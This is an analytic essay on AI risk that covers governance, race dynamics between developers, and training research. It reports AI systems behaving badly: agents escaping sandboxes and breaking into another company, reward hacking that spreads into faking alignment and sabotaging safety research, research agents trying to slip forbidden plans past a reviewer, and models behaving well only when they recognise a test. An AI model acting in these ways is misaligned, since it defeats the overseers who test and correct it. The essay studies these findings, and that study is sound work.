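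A licence controls who buys a chip, but Chinese AI developers could still use restricted chips by renting computing power in data centres abroad, until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against it on 16 November. A week later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Data centres are easier to police than software because they are large and fixed in place.

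These controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones. They could make AI safer if American companies used the extra time to be careful, but the controls don't require this.

The government has less say over when American companies release their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Trump had revoked President Biden's mandatory rules on his first day in office, 17 months earlier (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August to settle how the review would work. The terms are not public, and smaller developers objected to the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Even a mandatory review would miss models that companies use only internally, like the one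 behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Existing law also lets officials investigate after something has gone wrong. The FTC is examining several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A government task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Liability can deter a company from causing a blackout or a data breach because the victims can sue and the company can pay. It cannot deter a takeover in the same way, because nobody would be able to collect damages afterward. A takeover would harm the executives too, but their fear of it is a different incentive from the threat of a lawsuit.

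### The accord and the laws that may replace it

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an external auditor, and to have an independent committee of the board oversee both. The accord therefore covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes.

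However, the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares it to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. The accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

The accord now has dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to tell whether the companies have hired auditors, but it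 will be harder to tell whether the auditors have the access they need. A public promise may also have some legal force, since the FTC can pursue companies that deceive their customers.

The state laws could still change. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without her Republican co-author. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they can pass a bill through the House but would need Republican votes to override a veto by Trump.

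States can also retreat under pressure. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far rested on an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Unlike an alien fleet, AI companies can influence the rules meant to restrain them by lobbying and suing.

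### Why each company races

Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back or race. Higher numbers are better for a company and reflect everything it cares about, including its own safety.

| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A holds back | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

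An enforced penalty of 2 on racing reverses the result. Racing now gives A 2 if B holds back and 0 if B races, while holding back still gives A 3 or 1. Both companies therefore hold back, and neither incurs the penalty. Any certain penalty above 1 would have the same effect. If the regulator catches only some of the companies that race, a penalty of 2 works only when the chance of being caught is above one half.

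Real penalties are much smaller than this. If the numbers in the table stood for turnover, a 3% fine would cut the lone racer's 4 to 3.88, still far more than 3. Article 101 also penalizes breaches of particular duties, and developing AI quickly does not breach any of them.

If a penalty applied only to A, A would hold back and get 1, while B would race and get 4. This is the best argument against American rules that China does not share. Trump's administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and on these payoffs a country that slows down alone does worse than if neither did.

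### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each company chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI avoids disaster. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The company with the highest score builds the first transformative AI, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

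The danger depends on how close the teams are and how much they dislike losing to each other. Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures their enmity, and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. That gives it about *s* − *Δ*, while accepting defeat gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore accepts defeat only if

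*s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

and the leader cannot choose more safety than this without inviting it to cut corners. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the lead is 0.5, the chance falls to 50%. At *e* = 0.25, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.4. Two equally capable teams that hate losing at all will cut their safety to zero.

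Adding teams can increase the danger because it usually narrows the gap between the best two. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising result that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Under this model, published benchmark scores could make the race more dangerous by showing the companies how close they are.

The model assumes that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every company equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which companies race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is.

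To see how this happens, suppose that the risk of a disaster lowers each company's expected payoff in the table above by *x* if at least one of them races. When B races, A gets 2 − *x* by racing and 1 − *x* by holding back. A faces the same danger either way, so racing is better however large *x* is. When B holds back, A gets 4 − *x* by racing and 3 by holding back, so it prefers to hold back if *x* is greater than 1. Both companies holding back and both racing are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

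### When rivals can hold back without a law

Companies make this decision repeatedly. If they play the same game every year, A can hold back until B races, then race forever. Let *δ* be the value that a company puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back is worthwhile if *δ* is at least one half, because the one-time gain of 1 from racing is no more than the later losses.

The bargain works only if A notices that B is racing. If A takes *L* years to notice, B collects 4 in each of those years, and the bargain holds only if *δ*^*L* is at least one half. When *δ* is 0.8, the bargain holds with a delay of three years (0.51) but not four (0.41). Real delays are shorter, but a company could also gain a decisive lead in less time.

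Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a more realistic version in which two profit-seeking companies can change their speed at any time. Society's ability to handle AI, called the safety threshold, also improves steadily, at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company is ahead of that threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

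From a tie at the threshold, keeping pace with safety pays both companies at least as well as racing together if the yearly risk that comes with racing is at least

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *α* measures how much a company's own progress raises its profits and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them. If racing together made both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety improved at half the top speed of development, the risk would have to be at least 5% a year. If profits grew by 40% a year, it would have to be 20%. Christiano's estimate of the risk for the next year, closer to 10% than to 1%, would favour pacing in the first case and possibly racing in the second.

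The companies' behaviour depends on the risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone, but permanent pacing from a tie is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. A company that is ahead controls the frontier by itself, so it can lower the risk by pausing until its rival catches up. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can advance.

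The companies in this model care only about their own profits. Any concern for the rest of humanity would make them more willing to slow down. The result is still not very reassuring, because the companies start to hold back only when the risk is already substantial.

Transparency helps in this model, whereas it hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the teams play only once and knowing more about a rival only helps a team decide how much safety to cut. When the game continues, a team can also respond to what it learns, which discourages the rival from racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The models that METR examined at Anthropic, which were months ahead of anything public, are an example of such hidden capabilities.

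### What the companies did

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits the simple game well. The company had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in a rewrite that month, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that is far ahead gives up little by pausing, but it gives up more as its rivals get closer.

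In July the leading AI companies signed a statement admitting "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help solve this problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which also calls for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI.

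On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, and he committed Anthropic to taking the first of these steps on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him the same day, and Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

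This agreement is not very surprising, because companies stuck with 2 each would like a rule that gets them 3 each. A company can therefore race and ask for a rule against racing without contradicting itself. Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October, around the time of the essay or soon after. But critics of regulation see a more selfish motive, since rules could protect the leading companies from newcomers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build such a "moat". A company with either motive could have written much the same essay. Letting outsiders inside is better evidence of sincerity, because it burdens the company and makes cheating harder.

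Amodei expected trouble with antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree to limit competition, and wanted the government to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. By early October, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Business Standard, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal*, 2026). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill us all if private agreements between companies control its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

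In the simple game, a penalty on racing leads both companies to hold back. The lawsuit shows that antitrust law may instead penalise an agreement to hold back. Crowell & Moring warns that the accord may also raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

Only a government can grant the waiver or impose a penalty on everyone, and Trump refused to do either. He called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and asked why industry leaders wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The game suggests that each leader wants rules that also apply to the others. Chinese state media were suspicious because Amodei's essay had also called for slowing China's progress and widening America's lead. China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

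The simple game, in which racing is always the better choice, does not explain why OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in September without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its agents had just broken into another company, and a further incident could have led to lost customers, lawsuits or worse. Companies hold back on their own when they expect to bear much of the damage themselves, which is the case for making them liable for more of it.

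### A longer list of makers

These controls work best when only a few companies can build dangerous AI, so open-weight models weaken them. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the best open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the leading models can.

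Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, no one can recall the copies. A regulator can fine the developer or forbid its next release, but it cannot easily find everyone who downloaded the model. Someone can also remove the model's safeguards without training a frontier model from scratch, so they may never approach the 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue that would bring them under SB 315's duties.

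A four-month lead also limits how long the leading companies can usefully slow down. If they stopped and everyone else continued at the same speed, open-weight developers would catch up in four months. If they went at half speed, it would take eight. After that, the safest companies would no longer be setting the frontier. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published work and products, and would slow down too if the leaders did.

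Far fewer companies can train such a model than people can download it. Training requires chips and data centres, which export controls and inspections can reach. But the number of companies is growing. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may train several of them, so there will be fewer developers than models, but each additional developer is another company that rules have to cover and another competitor in the race.

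### When human makers lower the danger

Because known companies build AI, a government can change how and when it arrives if its rules cover every developer close to the frontier, inspectors can detect racing within weeks, and the penalty is larger than the gain from racing. This control lowers the danger, and nobody could have it over an alien fleet. A few well-monitored companies can also hold back without a law if they care about the future and can see what the others are doing.

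Being built by companies makes AI more dangerous when several of them are nearly tied, hide their best models and expect to lose if they slow down. AI companies speed up and cut corners because of each other, whereas an alien fleet would not come faster because a second fleet was also on its way. The companies can also use their money and lawyers to weaken the rules, even if they all sincerely fear the outcome.

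In December 2026 the situation looks more like the dangerous case. The United States has binding controls on chips, but they target a rival country and do nothing to slow American companies. The EU can impose large fines, but its rules do not limit the speed of development, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The accord covers the right companies and the right stage of development, but the only penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. A government that wanted to change this would not need to invent much, since it could start by making the accord's audits compulsory and giving the companies a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss safety.

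## What developers can and cannot shape through training

Aliens would arrive with their aims already formed, whereas a developer spends months making choices while a model's behaviour takes shape. Barnett's picture of AIs that people shape for human roles depends on those choices working as intended. In many experiments, researchers have repeatedly found that training easily changes a model's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody meant to change.

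### Where developers make their choices

Commercial developers reveal little about their training, so research models give a better idea of the proportions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), far fewer than the leading commercial models. The table shows what went into the standard version, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

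| Stage | Amount | What it mainly settles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens of web text | Which facts, voices and characters the model can reproduce |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens of longer and better text | How well it handles long documents and exam questions |
| Fine-tuning | About 4 billion tokens, mostly example conversations | How it answers when someone addresses it as an assistant |
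| Preference training | 270,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other | Which of several possible answers it favours |

By this count, the model had processed about 99% of its text before anyone showed it how an assistant should behave.

Developers' choices begin even earlier, with the selection of data. Tice and colleagues could remove most discussion of AI by checking documents against a list of terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. But selection can miss harmful influences that aren't visible in the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April, gives an example. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the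 remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's letter. Fine-tuning then makes one kind of character the default. The biggest developers write down what that character should be like. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training (Jose and Stastny 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and writes test prompts aimed at particular clauses to check whether the model's answers comply (OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). Developers use such a document to decide which answers to encourage, but training must then instill the behavior, because a model does not execute the document the way a computer executes a program.

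Commercial developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring, but not how the model gets a high score.

Developers test several versions of a model and pick one, or none, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Picking the version with the best safety score also shapes behaviour, because it keeps any habit that raises the score, regardless of why the habit raises it.

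### LeCun, Hinton and "grown, not crafted"

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, is much less worried than Hinton about how this process will turn out. The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed both men in July 2025. In his paraphrase to Hinton, LeCun thinks AI systems are unlikely to end up misaligned because people would have to design bad intentions into them.

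Hinton replied that agents will adopt survival and power as subgoals. He first spoke of a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself. "It's not an instinct," he said, because the systems would work it out. He also cited the test in which a model resorted to blackmail. According to Digital Watch, he said that nobody had trained the model to do this and that it had learned to by absorbing a lot of text from the internet.

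Hinton's two explanations call for different remedies. If the model learned blackmail from human writing, a developer can change its training data. If a capable agent can work out from any goal that it must avoid being switched off, better training data will help much less. The experiments on training data are mostly relevant to the first explanation.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted". They argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, but nobody chose the individual numbers or can tell from them what the system will want. Their institute, MIRI, concludes in *The Problem* (2024) that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and it expects human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like today's methods. Some people at the leading companies also find the systems strange. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI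 titled a post about the difficulty of keeping ever more capable AI aligned "An Alien Mind", and in it he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

Developers can influence an AI even though it is "grown", much as breeders produce dogs that herd sheep without writing the dogs' genes. The important questions are how reliably developers get the behaviour they intend and how much unintended behaviour comes with it.

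### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Language models learn from web text, which contains many stories in which machines turn on people. If a model learns from these stories how an AI is expected to behave, warnings about hostile AI could help produce it. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and ran the first controlled experiment on it by training otherwise similar models on different text.

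The study used 4,174 test questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned and one misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, the AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The study compared four models. The first trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on text from which a filter had removed most mentions of AI and of menacing non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% AI-written documents in which an AI faces such a choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

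| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described the same scenarios as the article questions, with thousands of documents for each question. No documents matched the textbook questions, so those are the better test of whether the effect of training carried over to other scenarios. The effect of the good stories carried over, but that of the bad ones did not.

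A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model did only a little better than chance, and the one trained on extra hostile stories did no worse than chance. If these models simply copied the AIs they read about, the hostile stories should have pushed the figure far above 50%. Instead, a small model seems to have little inclination either way until it is trained on clear examples. The effect of the good stories lasted through fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. The model trained on hostile stories also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because fine-tuning can more easily discourage behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise.

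OpenAI then tried 230,000 of the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. Its researchers made three versions, adding the good stories to one, the bad stories to another and neither to the third. All three then went through the usual reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding, without safety training, which could have obscured the effect of the stories. On the multiple-choice questions, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by smaller amounts. In chat tests, the good and bad stories had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no stories. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment makes a model more familiar with the subject, so it learns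 good behaviour faster. They concede that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

The evidence gives people who fear AI little reason to keep quiet. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of hostile stories, roughly the length of five million newspaper articles. That raised misaligned choices by six points on the scenarios the stories described and did not raise them on the others, and the later training in OpenAI's study removed most such effects. A developer who is still worried does not need to censor anything, because adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. It worked almost as well when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of the base model's training. Adding good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points on average.

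### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning has produced more worrying surprises. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and other researchers have since found it in many models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced emergent misalignment in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 answers containing subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions on other topics, 30 times each. Another model judged between 17% and 35% of the answers misaligned. When the same models were fine-tuned on good advice from the same fields, at most one answer in 240 was judged misaligned.

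The researchers then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can name. Training on bad advice had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" chatbots, and weakened features for refusing requests and being an assistant. Manually turning up one of the strengthened features in a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, almost twice the worst result from fine-tuning. Turning up an assistant feature in a misaligned Llama model cut its bad answers from 23% to under 2%.

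Researchers searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found villains, stories of domination and control, and a good deal of mocking opinion writing. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was under 5%, in a model that by then gave incoherent answers a third of the time. When another model turned the pages into questions and answers, fine-tuning on those raised the rate to 10%, compared with 4% for questions and answers made from random pages.

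One interpretation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters and fine-tuning selects which one it plays as the assistant. On this account, training on bad advice about one subject makes the model more likely to play a villain, and so to behave badly on other subjects too. The evidence is suggestive at best. The four models are small, and the web pages were a stand-in for their real pretraining data, which is secret. Critics also think eight questions with an AI judge make an unrealistic test. But if the account is roughly right, films and novels matter mainly because they supply the possible characters, and mistakes in later training matter more because they affect which character the model plays.

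Somebody did put the bad medical advice into these models, as LeCun could object, but nobody designed the other behaviour that came with it. A developer whose fine-tuning data contained careless or dishonest answers on one subject could get the same result without noticing.

This spread can also help developers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training in honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat one trained with equal computing power on 44 of 53 alignment benchmarks. Training these traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating in other settings. The model became harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning, though it followed legitimate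 instructions as well as before. In the fine-tuning comparison, the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so part of the resistance to harmful fine-tuning may come from reinforcement learning in general.

### When cheating pays

A model can go wrong without anyone giving it harmful examples. During reinforcement learning, models often discover reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks whose tests could be fooled. Models that learned to cheat went on to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. This is the best evidence against LeCun's view, because the developer had only set a task and scored it carelessly.

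Jose and Stastny have reproduced the effect with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 coding problems and changed the tests so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the checks ran or by storing the expected answers, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. It soon cheated nearly every time. The researchers then tested its behavior in other scenarios. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules. The researchers check whether it invents a violation. Models that had learned to cheat scored worse across such tests than models trained on properly written problems.

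A simple remedy from the Anthropic study, called inoculation prompting, also worked here. The researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Presumably cheating with permission is much weaker evidence of an assistant's character than cheating against the user's wishes. The remedy may not work everywhere, since a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tried.

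Jose and Stastny tested whether they could protect a model in advance, so that later training would be safe even without special instructions. They trained it on 56,000 AI-written documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weak spots. Questioning suggested that this had worked, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four highest scores would all fall in that group is 1 in 126.

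The method did work with a second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Models that read them and then learned to cheat became more consequentialist. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association but are less effective at breaking an existing one, such as the one between cheating and being a bad AI. They tested one model with one set of tasks, and a company that trains on its principles at a much larger scale may do better. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who relies on a constitution or a spec, because a model can state the intended principles, defend them under pressure and then learn something quite different from its next round of training.

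### Ten failures, fixed by machine

The best evidence for control comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents worked on ten known problems, one at a time, in small open-weight models. The problems included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but never the test questions. The agents shared their results and could keep working for up to 48 hours.

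The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(*score* − *starting score*) / (1 − *starting score*)

A model that went from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method scored zero unless it improved all of them.

On all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI talks to the model and tries to elicit bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an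 hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had one try, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had noisy scores, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high by chance. Some of the gains described with the word "mitigate" were also modest. In follow-up runs on models agreeing with users' false beliefs, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

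A last experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could only write training data, and it tried more than 50 sets. The best set used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is very little data for so large a change. But the agent chose the best set using the same audit, which covered only the ten problems.

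The study's title includes an important qualifier that Anthropic's own posting, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out. Someone has to know about a problem and measure it well before an agent can work on it. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extended reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when the benefit of OpenAI's good stories disappeared.

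The agents also cheated, which monitors confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported method. The monitors could at least check against the scores, which don't exist for work that only human judgement can assess. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such work could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

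### Better behaviour or better guesses about tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it adds another way to be wrongly confident. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction *m* of the situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of

*m* × (1 − *a*)

If a model's real misbehaviour rate (*m*) is 20%, and it recognises and behaves well on 50% of tests (*a*), the measured rate is 10%. Training that halves the real rate lowers the measured rate to 5%. So does training that leaves the real rate unchanged but teaches the model to recognise 75% of tests. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, but users are safer only in the first.

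Several of the methods here could make models more aware of tests rather than better behaved. OpenAI warns that documents about alignment may do this. Thousands of stories about AIs facing a moral choice could easily teach a model what a test of its morals looks like. The 9% that Tice and colleagues report may reflect this effect, because their questions resemble the stories. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased test awareness in their larger models and in Opus 4.8. This rule is sensible, but it can detect only awareness that shows in what the model writes.

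Developers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. In one test for deception, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, has a new model write the next reply, and has another model check the new model's reasoning for signs of deceit. Because the conversations are real, little in them suggests a test. A comparable test for an agent is much harder to build, because the agent would need a believable company, network and colleagues to interact with.

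### When shaping makes AI safer

The experiments go against LeCun on a narrow point, because models that learned to cheat on coding tests also developed a wish to sabotage safety research that nobody had designed into them. The experiments also do not support the view that developers are as helpless as people watching an alien fleet approach, because developers can measure known failures and reduce them, sometimes with a few thousand examples. Good behavior learned in training can also generalize as widely as bad behavior. None of the experiments involved a system that could overpower anyone, so they neither support nor weaken MIRI's claim about superintelligence.

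Training lowers the danger if the improvement also appears in situations that the developer did not train on and that the model cannot easily recognise as tests, and if it survives later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues come nearest to showing this, because their gains extended to untrained subjects and withstood some attempts to undo them. The model that was trained on 56,000 documents and gave all the right answers about them is a warning. If a developer trains and tests a model with the same sort of question, the training may only teach it to behave well when observed.

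Developers can accidentally make a model more hostile by training it badly, whereas people could not do this to an alien fleet. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, which comes late in training, rewards whatever scores well and can undo what the model learned in earlier stages. Developers therefore need to check again for old failures after the last round of reinforcement learning, using tests that were not used to train or select the model.

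## What happens as the economy comes to depend on AI

The harm an AI model can do depends on the work customers give it as well as on how carefully its developer trains it. Unlike an alien fleet, AI is something people choose to buy and install, usually for good reasons, which gives them many chances to limit what it does. But the longer they rely on it, the harder it becomes to refuse, for example because they have closed the departments that used to do the work.

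### From a trial to a system that is hard to switch off

Suppose an insurance company tries AI in its claims department. At first a few clerks ask a chatbot to summarise long files, and check the summaries against the originals. The summaries are mostly right, so the company buys software that drafts a decision on every claim for a clerk to approve. Losing the software at this stage would slow the office down for a few weeks, but everyone there still knows how to judge a claim.

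The clerks approve nearly every draft, so the company lets the software settle small claims alone and raises the limit each year. The company needs fewer clerks and stops training new ones, while the experienced ones retire or get out of practice. It comes to sign contracts with garages and make promises to customers that depend on settling claims in seconds. To switch the software off, the company would have to spend a year or more hiring and training people while unpaid claims piled up.

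A company can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should, because each step is sensible at the time. Human skill can decline even before AI is good enough to replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage makes them need AI more.

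A simple rule shows how dependence changes the decision. The operator of an AI system should switch it off if

*p* × *H* > *B* + *R*

where *p* is the chance that the system causes a serious harm in the coming year, *H* is the size of that harm, *B* is the yearly benefit the operator would lose and *R* is the cost of rebuilding the human capacity to do the work. The table uses arbitrary units, with a 2% chance of a harm of 1,000.

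| | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Cost of rebuilding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 5 | 2 | Switch off, since 20 is more than 7 |
| Later | 20 | 40 | 60 | Keep running, since 20 is less than 100 |

The system is equally dangerous in both rows, but the chance of harm would have to exceed only 0.7% to justify switching it off early on, compared with 10% later.

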